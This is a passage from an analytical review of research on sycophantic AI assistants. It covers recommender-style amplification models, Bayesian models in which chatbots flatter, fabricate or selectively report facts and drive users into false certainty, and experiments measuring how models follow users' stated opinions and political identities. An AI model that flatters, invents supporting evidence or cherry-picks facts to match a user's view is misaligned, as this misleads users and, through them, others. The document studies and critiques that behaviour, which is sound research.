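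The last row departs from the formula because the scale ends at 1, which means completely in favour. Without that limit, the formula gives unbounded growth once γ(k − 1) reaches α, here at k = 3. When k is above about 2.1, the assistant's reply reaches 1 before the user's opinion settles. The opinion then settles at 0.47, the same value that an unbroken run of favourable articles would produce, and raising k further does not change it.

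Overshoot has its largest effect on people with mild leanings. At k = 2, someone who starts at 0.2 gains 0.2, while someone who starts at 0.8 gains less than 0.07 because the scale leaves the assistant little room to overshoot. A neutral user does not move. Two people who start at 0.2 and −0.2 end at 0.4 and −0.4, so the gap between them doubles. Each exchange closes only a tenth of the remaining distance, so an experiment with a single reply would measure a tenth of the eventual effect. The user who starts at 0.2 is at 0.22 after one reply, 0.28 after five and 0.33 after ten.

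In Dean and Morgenstern's model, views are arrows with a direction but no strength, so an assistant cannot overshoot a user's view by being more emphatic, but it can keep pointing past it. If every reply points 10 degrees away from the user's current view, always to the same side, as if each answer added a slightly grander interpretation, then with a step size of 0.1 each reply turns the user by about 0.9 degrees. A hundred replies turn the user through almost a right angle. A fixed item that started 10 degrees away could turn the user by no more than 10 degrees, because the user's view would stop turning once it lined up with the item.

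In the model of Kalimeris and colleagues, overshoot can reduce the shift in a user's preference. Doubling the reply's intensity roughly triples the first step for a user with a weak preference (a score of 0.2) but roughly halves it for a user with a score of 0.7, because drift shrinks at high scores.

### When agreement counts as a reason

An assistant can also state the user's position exactly as strongly as the user holds it, but add new arguments for that side alone. The arguments then push the user further toward that position. The Bayesian models in the next section formalize this case.

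Or the user may take agreement itself as a reason to be more confident. Suppose a man is 60 per cent sure that a rumour is true, the assistant's reply expresses the same 60 per cent, and he mistakes this for an independent judgement. Combining the two multiplies his odds of 1.5 to 1 by another 1.5, giving 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent. If the assistant mirrors each new figure and he repeats the mistake, his odds square each time and his confidence rises to 84 per cent and then 96, even though the assistant never expresses more confidence than he does. Few people would make this mistake three times in a row, but a weaker version of it would still push confidence in the same direction.

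This is the double counting that Qiu and colleagues describe, and it resembles the two recommender models in which liking leads to more liking. The score in those models is the logarithm of the odds that the user will like an item, so adding to the score multiplies the odds.

In these models, then, agreement alone does not amplify an opinion. Amplification requires the assistant to express a more extreme opinion than the user's or supply one-sided evidence, or the user to treat agreement as reinforcement.

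### Whether models of taste apply to belief

One objection is that beliefs, unlike tastes, also depend on evidence. For example, someone who wrongly thinks a bridge is closed can go and look.

The best reply is that the anchored model was about opinions from the start. Rossi and colleagues point out that the research tradition behind it uses the same kind of number for people's attitudes and for how certain they are of their beliefs. They also cite experiments on face-to-face and online discussion in which people's opinions moved closer together. I think this reply succeeds, but it also supports scepticism about mirroring.

 

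Those experiments support a rule in which people move towards the opinions they hear, so an assistant that mirrors a user's opinion leaves it unchanged. The models that predict growth from mirroring need evidence that hearing agreement strengthens a belief in the way that watching a video one likes strengthens a taste. The anchor probably also varies with the subject. Someone who is mistaken about a bridge will keep meeting evidence of the mistake, but someone who discusses a quarrel with her sister only with the assistant may hear nothing that corrects her view.

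A second difficulty is that a reply contains more than a position. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, simulated a social network whose users were language models with opinions on an 11-step scale. These simulated users responded differently to neutral and aggressive messages that took the same stance. The numerical models tested in the study did not capture this difference. Recommendations raised average polarization and extremization by up to 0.12 compared with a network without them. However, the simulated users had no memory of earlier posts beyond their current opinion, and language models may not react to an aggressive post as people do.

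One can defend the simple models by letting k stand for the total pull of a reply, including its tone and arguments. A user at 0.2 who receives mild agreement and three new arguments might respond as if the reply stood at 0.6. But researchers could not then read k off a transcript. They would have to estimate it from how far people's opinions moved, which is what the model should predict. The extra content may also work against the user's view, as when a reply sympathizes with doubts about a vaccine but mentions the trial that resolves them.

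In the equations, the thousandth agreement also counts as much as the first. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations, and someone who notices that an assistant agrees with everything may stop listening. If γ falls to zero in the anchored model, the opinion returns to where it started. Boredom may set in later with an assistant than with a feed, because an assistant can reword the same view every time, but that is a guess.

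### How the prediction has fared for recommenders

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans in all. In the first three, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each further video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. A slanted recommender offered three videos that took the same side as the previous video and one that took the other side, while a balanced recommender offered two of each. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

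With the slanted recommender, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives chose them 12 points less often, but attitudes barely moved. On an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the slanted recommender in one experiment made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. Nearly all the other effects on attitudes were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04.

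That result is only weak evidence against the anchored model, which predicts a very small effect here. The calculation counts every video as fully for or against, uses the same weights as before, and assumes that the two groups' choices differ by 6 to 12 points over four videos. The predicted difference in attitude is then only 0.015 to 0.03 on the index, around or below the smallest difference the experiments could detect. The users' part of the feedback loop was also weak, since people chose videos from their own side only 4 to 5 points more often than they would by chance.

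The fourth experiment comes closer to testing overshoot. About 1,000 people watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalation made no detectable difference, but the side the videos took did shift moderates' views. Because the participants were split into eight groups, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Liu and colleagues also analysed transcripts of real YouTube recommendations and found that the videos recommended after extreme ones were slightly milder, which corresponds to a k below 1.

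Their experiments cannot rule out effects that take months to build. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, had more time and a larger sample. For three months around the 2020 US election, they reduced what some of 23,377 Facebook users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such sources supplied 36.2 per cent of these users' feeds, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. The change had no measurable effect on eight outcomes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and the experiment could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.)

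Political posts made up only about 7 per cent of the typical American user's feed. The experiment also tested removing agreement, which is different from adding it. In the anchored model, an opinion drifts back when the user sees less agreeable content, so the null result is evidence against a large effect of that kind. In the model of Kalimeris and colleagues, showing an item less often slows further growth in the user's preference for it but does not undo past growth, so a user whose preferences had already hardened would show no change.

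In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off for those who already had it changed nothing. People newly exposed to the algorithm had begun to follow conservative activists, and these accounts would have stayed in their feeds even with the algorithm switched off. The users' own choices could therefore sustain the algorithm's initial effect, in a kind of feedback loop.

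The shift may not be preference amplification, though, because the algorithm promoted conservative posts to everyone, including Democrats, rather than simply returning each user's own view. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, but Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to establish differences between the groups. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one.

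A more targeted change did affect those feelings. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, raised or lowered the number of posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity in the X feeds of 1,256 people. Within ten days, those who saw more of these posts felt colder towards the other party, and those who saw fewer felt warmer. Feeds can evidently change people's feelings, but the clearest shifts came from changing the kind of content, and none of these experiments isolates the effect of matching content more closely to a user's opinion.

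### Predictions for an agreeable assistant

The table applies the models to a user who already leans one way. None of the models tracks entrenchment as a separate quantity, and only the last row deals with confidence directly. The other entries assume that the model's number represents a degree of certainty.

| Model | Extremity under exact mirroring | Extremity under overshoot | Confidence | Levelling off |
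|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, positive δ | Grows | Same as mirroring, since an item has no strength | Rises with each accepted reply | None |
| Kalimeris and colleagues | Grows | Grows faster from a weak preference, more slowly from a firm one | Rises, mostly in the early exchanges | Slows to a crawl but never quite stops |
| Dean and Morgenstern | No change | Direction turns if replies stay ahead of the user | Not represented | Stops once the user catches up |
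| Rossi and colleagues | No change | Grows, from 0.2 to at most 0.47 in the example | Unchanged by mirroring, raised by overshoot | Yes, below the extreme |
| User who takes agreement for an independent judgement | On a yes-or-no question, the same as confidence | Faster than under mirroring | Rises from 60 to 96 per cent in three exchanges | Only near certainty |

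## Bayesian models of a user and an agreeable chatbot

When a chatbot agrees by offering facts, its user has to judge how much each fact should count. Bayes' rule is the standard account of how to do that. In its odds form,

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true) / (chance of it if the claim is false).

Suppose a woman thinks vaccines are as likely to be dangerous as safe, odds of 1 to 1. She then reads that a child had a severe reaction to a flu shot. If such a headline appears on 60 per cent of days in a world where vaccines are dangerous and on 40 per cent of days in a world where they are safe, reading it multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5. Her odds become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent. A second such headline raises them to 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent, and a reassuring one then brings her back to 60 per cent. Her final odds depend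 only on how many more alarming headlines than reassuring ones she has read.

This arithmetic assumes that the headlines reach her by chance. If someone picks them to suit her, the alarming headline might have arrived in either world, and the fraction should be closer to 1. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) calls ignoring this "selection neglect". Two papers from February 2026 analyze how selection neglect affects someone who talks to an agreeable chatbot. They model agreement differently, and the difference matters a good deal.

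### A conversation in four steps

Chandra and colleagues model a user who is undecided on a single question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are dangerous or safe. In the model, vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices one of the two opinions, picking at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in seven rounds out of ten and says the opposite in the other three.
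2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot chooses one claim to report.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Each reply is sycophantic with probability π, which is fixed throughout the conversation, and otherwise impartial. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever, true or false, would most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced. The chatbot has no aim of its own, so if the user switches sides, its sycophantic replies switch too.

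The "naive" user assumes that every reply is impartial, so each one multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. If she starts at 50 per cent, twelve more replies for one side than for the other multiply her odds by about 130 and raise her belief in that side to 99.2 per cent. Eleven more would raise it to just under 99 per cent.

Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user reaches 99 per cent confidence in the false answer at any point within 100 rounds, even if the user later recovers.

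### How often the naive user spirals

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. This fits a hand calculation, in which the chance that misleading facts ever get twelve ahead of accurate ones is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 per cent. Several figures below also come from applying the models' rules by hand and do not appear in the papers. Spirals were significantly more common at every π from 0.1 upwards than with the impartial chatbot. The rate works out at about 30 per cent at π = 0.5, the low end of the range they take as a rough guide to real assistants.

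At π = 1 the rate reached one half, because the replies then carry no information about vaccines and the user is as likely to end up certain of one answer as of the other. Under the model's rules, she ends up with the opinion she voiced first about 74 per cent of the time, so Chandra and colleagues overstate its effect when they say it determines the outcome. After one supporting reply she is only 60 per cent sure and may well voice the other opinion next.

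Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, rebuilt the model and ran it for 50 rounds instead of the original 100. The spiral rate was 44.5 per cent at π = 0.8 and 50.6 per cent at π = 1, so the extra rounds make little difference to heavily sycophantic conversations.

Some of this damage comes from falsehood alone. To separate that effect from the effect of agreement, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that makes things up just as often as the sycophant but at random, regardless of what the user has said. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophant at every π above zero. At π = 1, its replies are equivalent to fair coin tosses, and a naive user would reach 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds about 23 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent with the sycophant. The difference comes from the feedback loop, because the user's later messages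 reinforce the sycophant's errors but not the random chatbot's.

### Sticking to the facts and warning the user

Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. One was to forbid the chatbot to make anything up. This "factual sycophant" reports whichever of its two facts better supports the opinion the user just voiced, and must report one even if both contradict that opinion. The naive user spiralled less often than before, but when π was 0.1 or higher, still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

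When a user voices the false opinion, the chatbot gives her a fact in its favour if at least one of the two facts supports it. The probability of this is 1 − (3/5)², or 64 per cent, compared with 40 per cent from an impartial chatbot. When she voices the true opinion, only 16 per cent of replies favour the false one. At π = 1, replies are equally likely to favour either opinion when her belief in the falsehood is about 71 per cent. The conversation tends to move her towards the truth below that level and away from it above. If she starts with a 50 per cent belief in each opinion, she would eventually spiral in about 15 per cent of conversations.

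That number depends heavily on the chatbot having only two facts to choose from. With ten, it could find support for the false opinion 99 per cent of the time without lying, so the remedy would achieve almost nothing. A chatbot that can search the web has far more than ten facts to choose from on most contested subjects.

The other remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues' "informed" user knows how the chatbot chooses sycophantic replies but not how often it does so. She begins by treating every value of π as equally likely and revises that estimate alongside her belief about vaccines. If the replies keep agreeing with what she has just said, she concludes that π is high and discounts them, and her belief stays close to 50 per cent.

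| | Chatbot may make things up | Chatbot sticks to the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Above the impartial baseline from π = 0.1 to 1, reaching one half | Above baseline from π = 0.1 to 1, at lower rates |
| Informed user | Above baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5, declining from 0.6 | Above baseline from π = 0.2 to 1 |

The informed user spirals far less often than the naive one. Her risk from a chatbot that makes things up falls at high π because the flattery becomes obvious. When π is 0.8 or higher, random fabrication is more dangerous to her than sycophancy, because random replies have no link to her remarks that she could notice.

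The informed user does worse against the factual sycophant than against the fabricating one. Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect when the chatbot only selects facts, and the rates of agreement support them. When the user is undecided, an impartial chatbot agrees with her half the time, a fully sycophantic factual one about 74 per cent of the time, and a fully sycophantic fabricator every time. The factual sycophant's record is therefore easier to mistake for honest evidence. Even so, combining the remedies leaves her better off than the naive user at every sycophancy rate π.

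Someone who knows how she is being flattered can still be misled. Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a theory of the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow. In its standard example, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect forensic test would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor instead commissions a test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, so the judge, who knows how the test works and reasons correctly, convicts all 60.

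The prosecutor cannot change the judge's average belief, though. The judge's belief in guilt is 50 per cent in 60 of every 100 trials and zero in the other 40, which averages to the original 30 per cent. Economists call this constraint Bayes plausibility, and it also limits the risk to the informed user. Averaged over the values of π that she considers equally likely, her chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, however long she talks. If it were higher, the beliefs she held with 99 per cent confidence would be wrong too often for someone who reasons correctly. Konigsberg found a rate below 0.2 per cent at every π tested.

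The claim that even ideal reasoners spiral therefore depends on which user counts as ideal. The alarming rates are for the naive user, who applies Bayes' rule perfectly to a false picture of the chatbot. *Misspecified Bayesianism*, an economics working paper, calls such people misspecified Bayesians and shows that they could end up believing almost anything when there are finitely many possible answers and they have ruled none out. The informed user has a better claim to be ideal, and she seldom spirals. The Decoder's headline, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, doesn't distinguish between the two users and describes a set of simulations as a proof.

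Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter at scale, citing the remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people. That is true of real risks, but this model can't be used to estimate how many people a chatbot would delude. By the same arithmetic, a perfectly impartial chatbot would delude about eight million naive users out of a billion.

### Agreement in proportion to belief

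Chandra's sycophant always picks the most flattering thing to say. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a milder kind of agreement, in which the chatbot produces examples as if the user's stated hypothesis were true. This chatbot sometimes gives reassuring news to a user who fears that vaccines are dangerous, because some news about vaccines would be reassuring even if they were dangerous.

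Write p(h) for the user's current belief in a hypothesis h. She states a hypothesis h*, chosen with probability p(h*), and the chatbot produces an example d with probability p(d|h*), the chance of that example if h* were true. She takes d for independent evidence, so her new belief in h is

p(d|h) p(h) / Σₕ′ p(d|h′) p(h′).

To find her average new belief, multiply this by the chance that the chatbot produces d, and add up over all possible examples. That chance depends on which hypothesis she happened to state, so it is Σₕ* p(d|h*) p(h*). This is the denominator of the fraction above, with a different letter for the hypothesis. The two cancel:

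average new belief in h = Σ_d p(d|h) p(h) = p(h).

The last step holds because the chances of all the possible examples under h add up to one. So, on average, the conversation doesn't change the user's belief. She also can't detect the problem from the examples alone, because each kind arrives exactly as often as she expects.

Each individual user nevertheless grows certain. Batista and Griffiths explain this by supposing that the chatbot keeps drawing examples from the hypothesis the user stated at the start. The user learns from these examples as she would if that hypothesis were true, so her belief concentrates on it. Their result about the average assumes instead that she states a new hypothesis each round. Both assumptions produce the same sequences of examples with the same probabilities, so the conclusion holds under either one.

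If a hundred people who are each 70 per cent sure of something talk to this chatbot for long enough, about 70 of them will become nearly certain of it and about 30 nearly certain of the opposite. Their average belief will still be 70 per cent, so a trial that measured only average movement towards people's original leaning would show no effect, even though everyone had become far more confident. An unbiased chatbot, which draws its examples from the world as it is, would lead all hundred to the true hypothesis if they were considering it.

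### Which beliefs each kind of agreement strengthens

To compare the two kinds of agreement using the same numbers, suppose a user is 70 per cent sure of a claim. A supporting reply multiplies her odds by 1.5, which raises her belief to 78 per cent, and an opposing reply divides them by 1.5, which lowers it to 61 per cent.

With proportional agreement, she voices the claim with probability 0.7 and then gets a supporting example 60 per cent of the time. When she voices the opposite, she gets an example supporting the claim 40 per cent of the time. Overall, 54 per cent of replies support the claim, so her expected belief is 0.54 × 0.778 + 0.46 × 0.609 = 0.70. A chatbot that always validates what she has just said supports the claim with probability 0.7, which raises her expected belief to 0.7 × 0.778 + 0.3 × 0.609, or about 0.73.

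An undecided user also becomes 99 per cent sure of one side or the other faster under validation, after an average of about 17 replies, compared with about 59 under proportional agreement.

The gap between 0.70 and 0.73 is small, but it accumulates. The table shows the share of users who end up nearly certain of a claim, by how strongly they believed it at the start. It assumes that neither chatbot's replies depend on whether the claim is true.

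| Initial belief in the claim | Nearly certain of it after proportional agreement | Nearly certain of it after constant validation |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12% | Under 0.1% |
| 31% | 31% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 69% | 69% | 90% |
| 88% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

Constant validation amplifies a person's existing leaning, much as overshoot does in the recommender models. Proportional agreement, like exact mirroring, leaves the average belief unchanged, but it moves individuals to one extreme or the other.

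In the top row, a user who gives a false idea a 12 per cent chance almost never spirals with Chandra's sycophant, even at π = 1. She voices the true opinion in most rounds, and the chatbot's agreement makes her certain of that instead. This fits poorly with the popular story, in which a chatbot turns a faint suspicion into a conviction. For faint suspicions, the milder form of agreement is more dangerous.

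I doubt that real conversations follow the first step of the round, because people don't raise claims in proportion to how strongly they believe them. Someone who is 88 per cent confident that vaccines are safe, but has a nagging worry, will probably ask about the worry repeatedly and not mention her confidence. If she raised the worry in every round, constant validation would take her belief that vaccines are unsafe from 12 to 99 per cent in 17 replies. The same change matters for Batista and Griffiths, because if the user at 70 per cent always stated the claim she leaned towards, even proportional agreement would raise her expected belief to 71 per cent after one reply. What people choose to tell a chatbot may therefore affect their beliefs as much as its answers do.

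### What the models leave out

Both papers assume that the user hears about the subject only from the chatbot. Suppose she also comes across true facts elsewhere, each as informative as one of the chatbot's. Three in five of these facts point towards the truth and two in five away from it, so each moves her towards the truth by an average of a fifth of a step, where one step multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. A fully sycophantic chatbot that makes things up moves a convinced user a whole step the other way with every reply, so she would need five outside facts per reply to offset it on average. Against a factual sycophant with two facts to choose from, two outside facts per reply would be more than enough. Stronger evidence, such as a study whose result is ten times as likely if vaccines are safe, would undo nearly six agreeing replies.

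In both models, the user also forgets nothing, so every earlier reply keeps its full effect as new ones arrive. In Mehta and colleagues' model of real chat logs, by contrast, a message's influence decays. Forgetting limits how far agreement can move her. If a fifth of the accumulated effect wore off before each new reply, unbroken agreement would make an initially undecided user at most 88 per cent confident. If a tenth wore off, the limit would be 98 per cent.

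Real people may also weigh evidence differently from Bayes' rule. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes several ways this could happen when people work with an AI system. They may give all evidence too little weight, stay too close to their starting belief, or discount evidence that contradicts them. Someone who gave each of Chandra's replies half its proper weight would need a surplus of 23 replies to reach 99 per cent, up from 12. Someone who moved only half as far from an even starting belief as Bayes' rule required would never get past 75 per cent. Discounting contrary evidence would have the opposite effect, because opposing replies interrupt a spiral. Real people could therefore do better or worse than the naive Bayesian user. A stubborn person who barely listens to the chatbot would even resist better than the ideal user, whom Chandra and colleagues treat as an upper limit on how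 well real people could resist.

The division into naive and informed users leaves out people who notice the flattery and like it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what ChatGPT users write about sycophancy. Some said that constant validation had made its feedback meaningless, which is roughly how the informed user reacts. But about 10 per cent of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour. If users still count a chatbot's praise as evidence, knowing that it flatters them does not protect them.

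The restriction to one question with two answers is harder to fix. The simulations measure only growing certainty about a single fixed claim, so they cannot represent a belief that grows more ambitious, such as a theory about geometry that becomes a theory about all numbers. An apparent spiral may be a chain of separate claims, each of which the user accepts with only moderate confidence before going on to the next.

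Finally, the models do not explain entrenchment. One opposing reply divides the user's odds by 1.5 whether she is undecided or nearly certain, which lowers her confidence from 50 per cent to 40, but from 99.2 per cent only to 98.9. She looks stubborn at 99.2 per cent because many past replies support her belief, but she gives new evidence the same weight as before.

### Extensions since February 2026

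Later theoretical work has mostly built on Chandra's model. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) presents an empirical challenge. It cites Batista and Griffiths among the grounds for concern but says its own evidence should ease such worries.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add a pull back towards the user's ordinary view. They write H for the logarithm of her odds on the false belief, so that zero means undecided. In the simplest case, where she has no prior tilt either way,

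rate of change of H = aH − 2r sinh(H).

Here a is the strength of the feedback, which is the chatbot's tendency to echo multiplied by the user's taste for flattery. The rate at which she would switch between the two views if left alone is r, and sinh(H) is close to H when H is small but grows exponentially when H is large. If a is below 2r, the pull is stronger than the feedback and she returns to being undecided. If a is above 2r, the undecided state is unstable and she settles on one of the two views. Because a is a product, it is zero for a user who is indifferent to flattery, so she returns to being undecided however sycophantic the chatbot is.

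Ghosh and colleagues describe the resulting beliefs as unshakeable, but their equation suggests something milder. When the feedback is twice the threshold, belief settles at about 90 per cent. Holding it at 99 per cent would require feedback more than ten times the threshold. This is due to the exponential pull, which comes from the assumption that people switch views at fixed rates, not from data on users.

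In the equation, outside evidence acts as a steady push towards the truth, and a strong enough push removes the false resting point. A factual sycophant is harder to deal with because it selects evidence to match the user's current belief. That evidence adds to the feedback and makes the threshold easier to cross. Ghosh and colleagues suggest testing for sycophancy by starting several separate conversations from near neutrality, leaning slightly one way or the other, and seeing whether the chatbot's evidence changes to favour whichever side the user leans towards.

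Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, put these users into a social network in which people also drift towards their neighbours' views. In their simulations, the network held on to the false belief until they turned a small fraction of its best-connected members into "teachers", who moved steadily towards the truth and ignored everyone else. The rest eventually followed. This result is nearly built into the equations, however, because the teachers keep moving in the right direction forever and pull harder on their neighbours the further they go. Unlike these teachers, real experts also talk to chatbots, and their friends can stop listening to them.

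In Chandra's model, the chatbot's level of sycophancy, π, never changes. A more convinced user gets supporting replies more often, but each reply is no stronger than before. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a model by Gallacher (2026) lets the chatbot's sycophancy respond to how satisfied the user is, which speeds up the spiral. This brings the model closer to a full feedback loop.

Konigsberg simulates a user who spends 50 rounds with the chatbot and then ten with a friend who assumes she is an honest informant. When the chatbot was fully sycophantic and the user naive, the friend's average belief in the truth was 11.4 percentage points lower than when the chatbot was impartial. With an informed user, it was still 9.8 points lower. Konigsberg concludes that vigilance protects the user but hardly anyone else, and that sycophancy resembles pollution in harming people who had no part in it.

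What Konigsberg calls contagion is, on average, only the loss of knowledge that the user would otherwise have passed on to a friend. A fully sycophantic chatbot's replies contain no information about which answer is true, so by symmetry a friend who starts undecided, at 50 per cent, also ends there on average. A user taught by an impartial chatbot would have brought the friend up to about 61 per cent. The average hides a difference between naive and informed users. About half of the naive users are certain of a falsehood and push their friends towards it, while the informed users mostly remain unsure and have little to pass on. Restricting the chatbot to facts cut the loss for the naive user's friend from 11.4 points to 1.6, again with only two facts for the chatbot to choose from.

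## Measurements of how far assistants follow their users

The Bayesian models assume that a chatbot's replies follow the opinion the user has just expressed. Researchers can check this fairly easily by attaching different opinions to the same question. The third step of the loop, in which a more convinced user gets stronger agreement from the chatbot, is harder to test, and there is much less evidence for it.

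### Agreement with opinions and with labels

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues published a set of tests that researchers still use. In one of them, a user asks for feedback on an argument, a poem or some mathematics and says they like or dislike it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran this test on GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, with no instructions about how agreeable to be. When the user wrote "I really like" the work, the feedback became more positive in 94.7 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. When the user wrote "I really dislike" it, the feedback became more positive in 2.2 per cent. On opinion questions with two possible answers, the model picked the one that matched the user's stated view 72 to 80 per cent of the time; 50 per cent would indicate no influence.

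Nearly all assistants tend to follow their users. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, put 20 personal decisions to 106 models, including the recent GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A typical question asked whether Luna was the better name for a new cat. Adding a statement such as "I've settled on Luna" raised the rate of agreement by 24 percentage points on average, and the rate rose in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh ran every question for both options, so any bias a model had toward one of them cancels out.

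An assistant can also adjust its answer to the kind of person it guesses is asking. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this separately from agreement with a stated opinion. They gave 13 models neutral news items on 450 American policy questions and asked for a short commentary on each. Some prompts added a first-person opinion from the user, others described the user as one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center, such as "Committed Conservatives", and some did both. Three models, two of them also among the 13, scored each commentary from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

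Political labels and stated opinions both moved the commentaries, but rarely in the same models. Kimi-K2.5 shifted by 15.8 points between right-wing and left-wing labels, but moved slightly against stated opinions, by 5.2 points. Llama-3.3-70B shifted by only 4.6 points with the label and by 10.3 with the opinion. Across the 13 models, the ranking by label shift was close to the reverse of the ranking by opinion shift, with a correlation of −0.76. When a prompt contained both signals, the total shift was about as large as the shift from the stronger signal alone.

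This matters for the loop because a label stays the same when the user's opinion changes. When a user labelled a "Committed Conservative" voiced a left-leaning opinion, Kimi-K2.5's commentary moved 6.9 points to the right. Such an assistant resembles a recommender that always shows the same item. It would pull an unusual conservative towards the typical conservative view rather than amplify the user's own opinion.

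Some of the agreement also took the form of selected evidence, as one would expect from Chandra's factual sycophant. The judges marked 9 per cent of the neutral commentaries as leaving out one side's facts or arguments, compared with 28 per cent with a stated opinion and 20 per cent with only a label. Fu and colleagues used models both to write the prompts and to score the answers, and the scores correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings of 100 answers.

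### A chatbot that starts by disagreeing

Those tests use a single message. In Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, real people argued with a chatbot at length. (The first author is not the Jiang of the recommender theorems.) The researchers recruited 266 Americans and gave each one a topic from a list of 50, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for children. They then assigned people at random to three conditions:

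- a control group, which read a fixed statement against their view and could search the web
- a standard chatbot, GPT-4o, with instructions to argue against their view
- a personalized chatbot with the same instructions, plus the participant's demographic details, a one-sentence self-portrait, answers to related survey questions, and initial rating and argument on the topic.

The conversations lasted at least ten minutes and five messages. Participants rated their agreement before and after on a nine-point scale, which the researchers compressed to five points. The researchers determined the chatbot's final position by having it rate its own agreement in light of the whole conversation.

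| | Control | Standard chatbot | Personalized chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in the person's rating | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Average change in the chatbot's rating | – | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| Gap between person and chatbot, before | – | 3.46 | 3.54 |
| Gap between person and chatbot, after | – | 1.71 | 1.65 |

After adjustment for topic, talking to the standard chatbot added 0.12 points to the change in people's own ratings, and talking to the personalized one added 0.18. Neither effect was statistically significant (p = 0.48 and 0.34). The adjusted shifts in the chatbots' positions were 1.20 and 1.46 points, both highly statistically significant.

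People in the chatbot groups moved by nearly a full point on average on a five-point scale, and 73 of the 166 reported a different opinion afterwards, so the summary that human opinions barely shifted needs some care. They didn't move detectably more than people who had read a statement. The average is of absolute changes, which count a move towards the chatbot the same as a move away from it, so it can't show whether anyone became more extreme.

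Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues conclude that personalization amplified the shifts on both sides, but their results section contains no direct test of one chatbot against the other. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the difference in the chatbots' movement at 0.29 points with a standard error of 0.17, so chance could plausibly account for it. For the people, the difference was 0.06. The most suggestive result is that six people in the personalized group, against one in the standard group, moved so far that they swapped sides with the chatbot. That is persuasion away from an initial leaning, the opposite of amplification. (The three group sizes also add up to 249, although the paper gives 259 as the number analysed.)

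The chatbot began opposed to the user's position and moved towards the middle, but on average it didn't come to agree. In the anchored model, k rose from well below zero towards zero, so the experiment doesn't test whether an assistant that already agrees goes on to overshoot. Nor does it establish that the users' arguments caused the shift. The effect of the original instruction may have worn off as the conversation grew, or the chatbot may have built on its own earlier concessions. According to the paper's abstract, personal stories were the most likely trigger, but in the results the chatbot's stance shifted after about 40 per cent of messages with a personal story, much the same as for logical arguments (41 per cent) and emotional appeals (40 per cent).

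Stances appeared to level off as conversations went on. With each exchange, the chance of a change in stance fell by about 1.1 percentage points for the chatbot and by 1.6 for the person.

### Longer conversations and stored profiles

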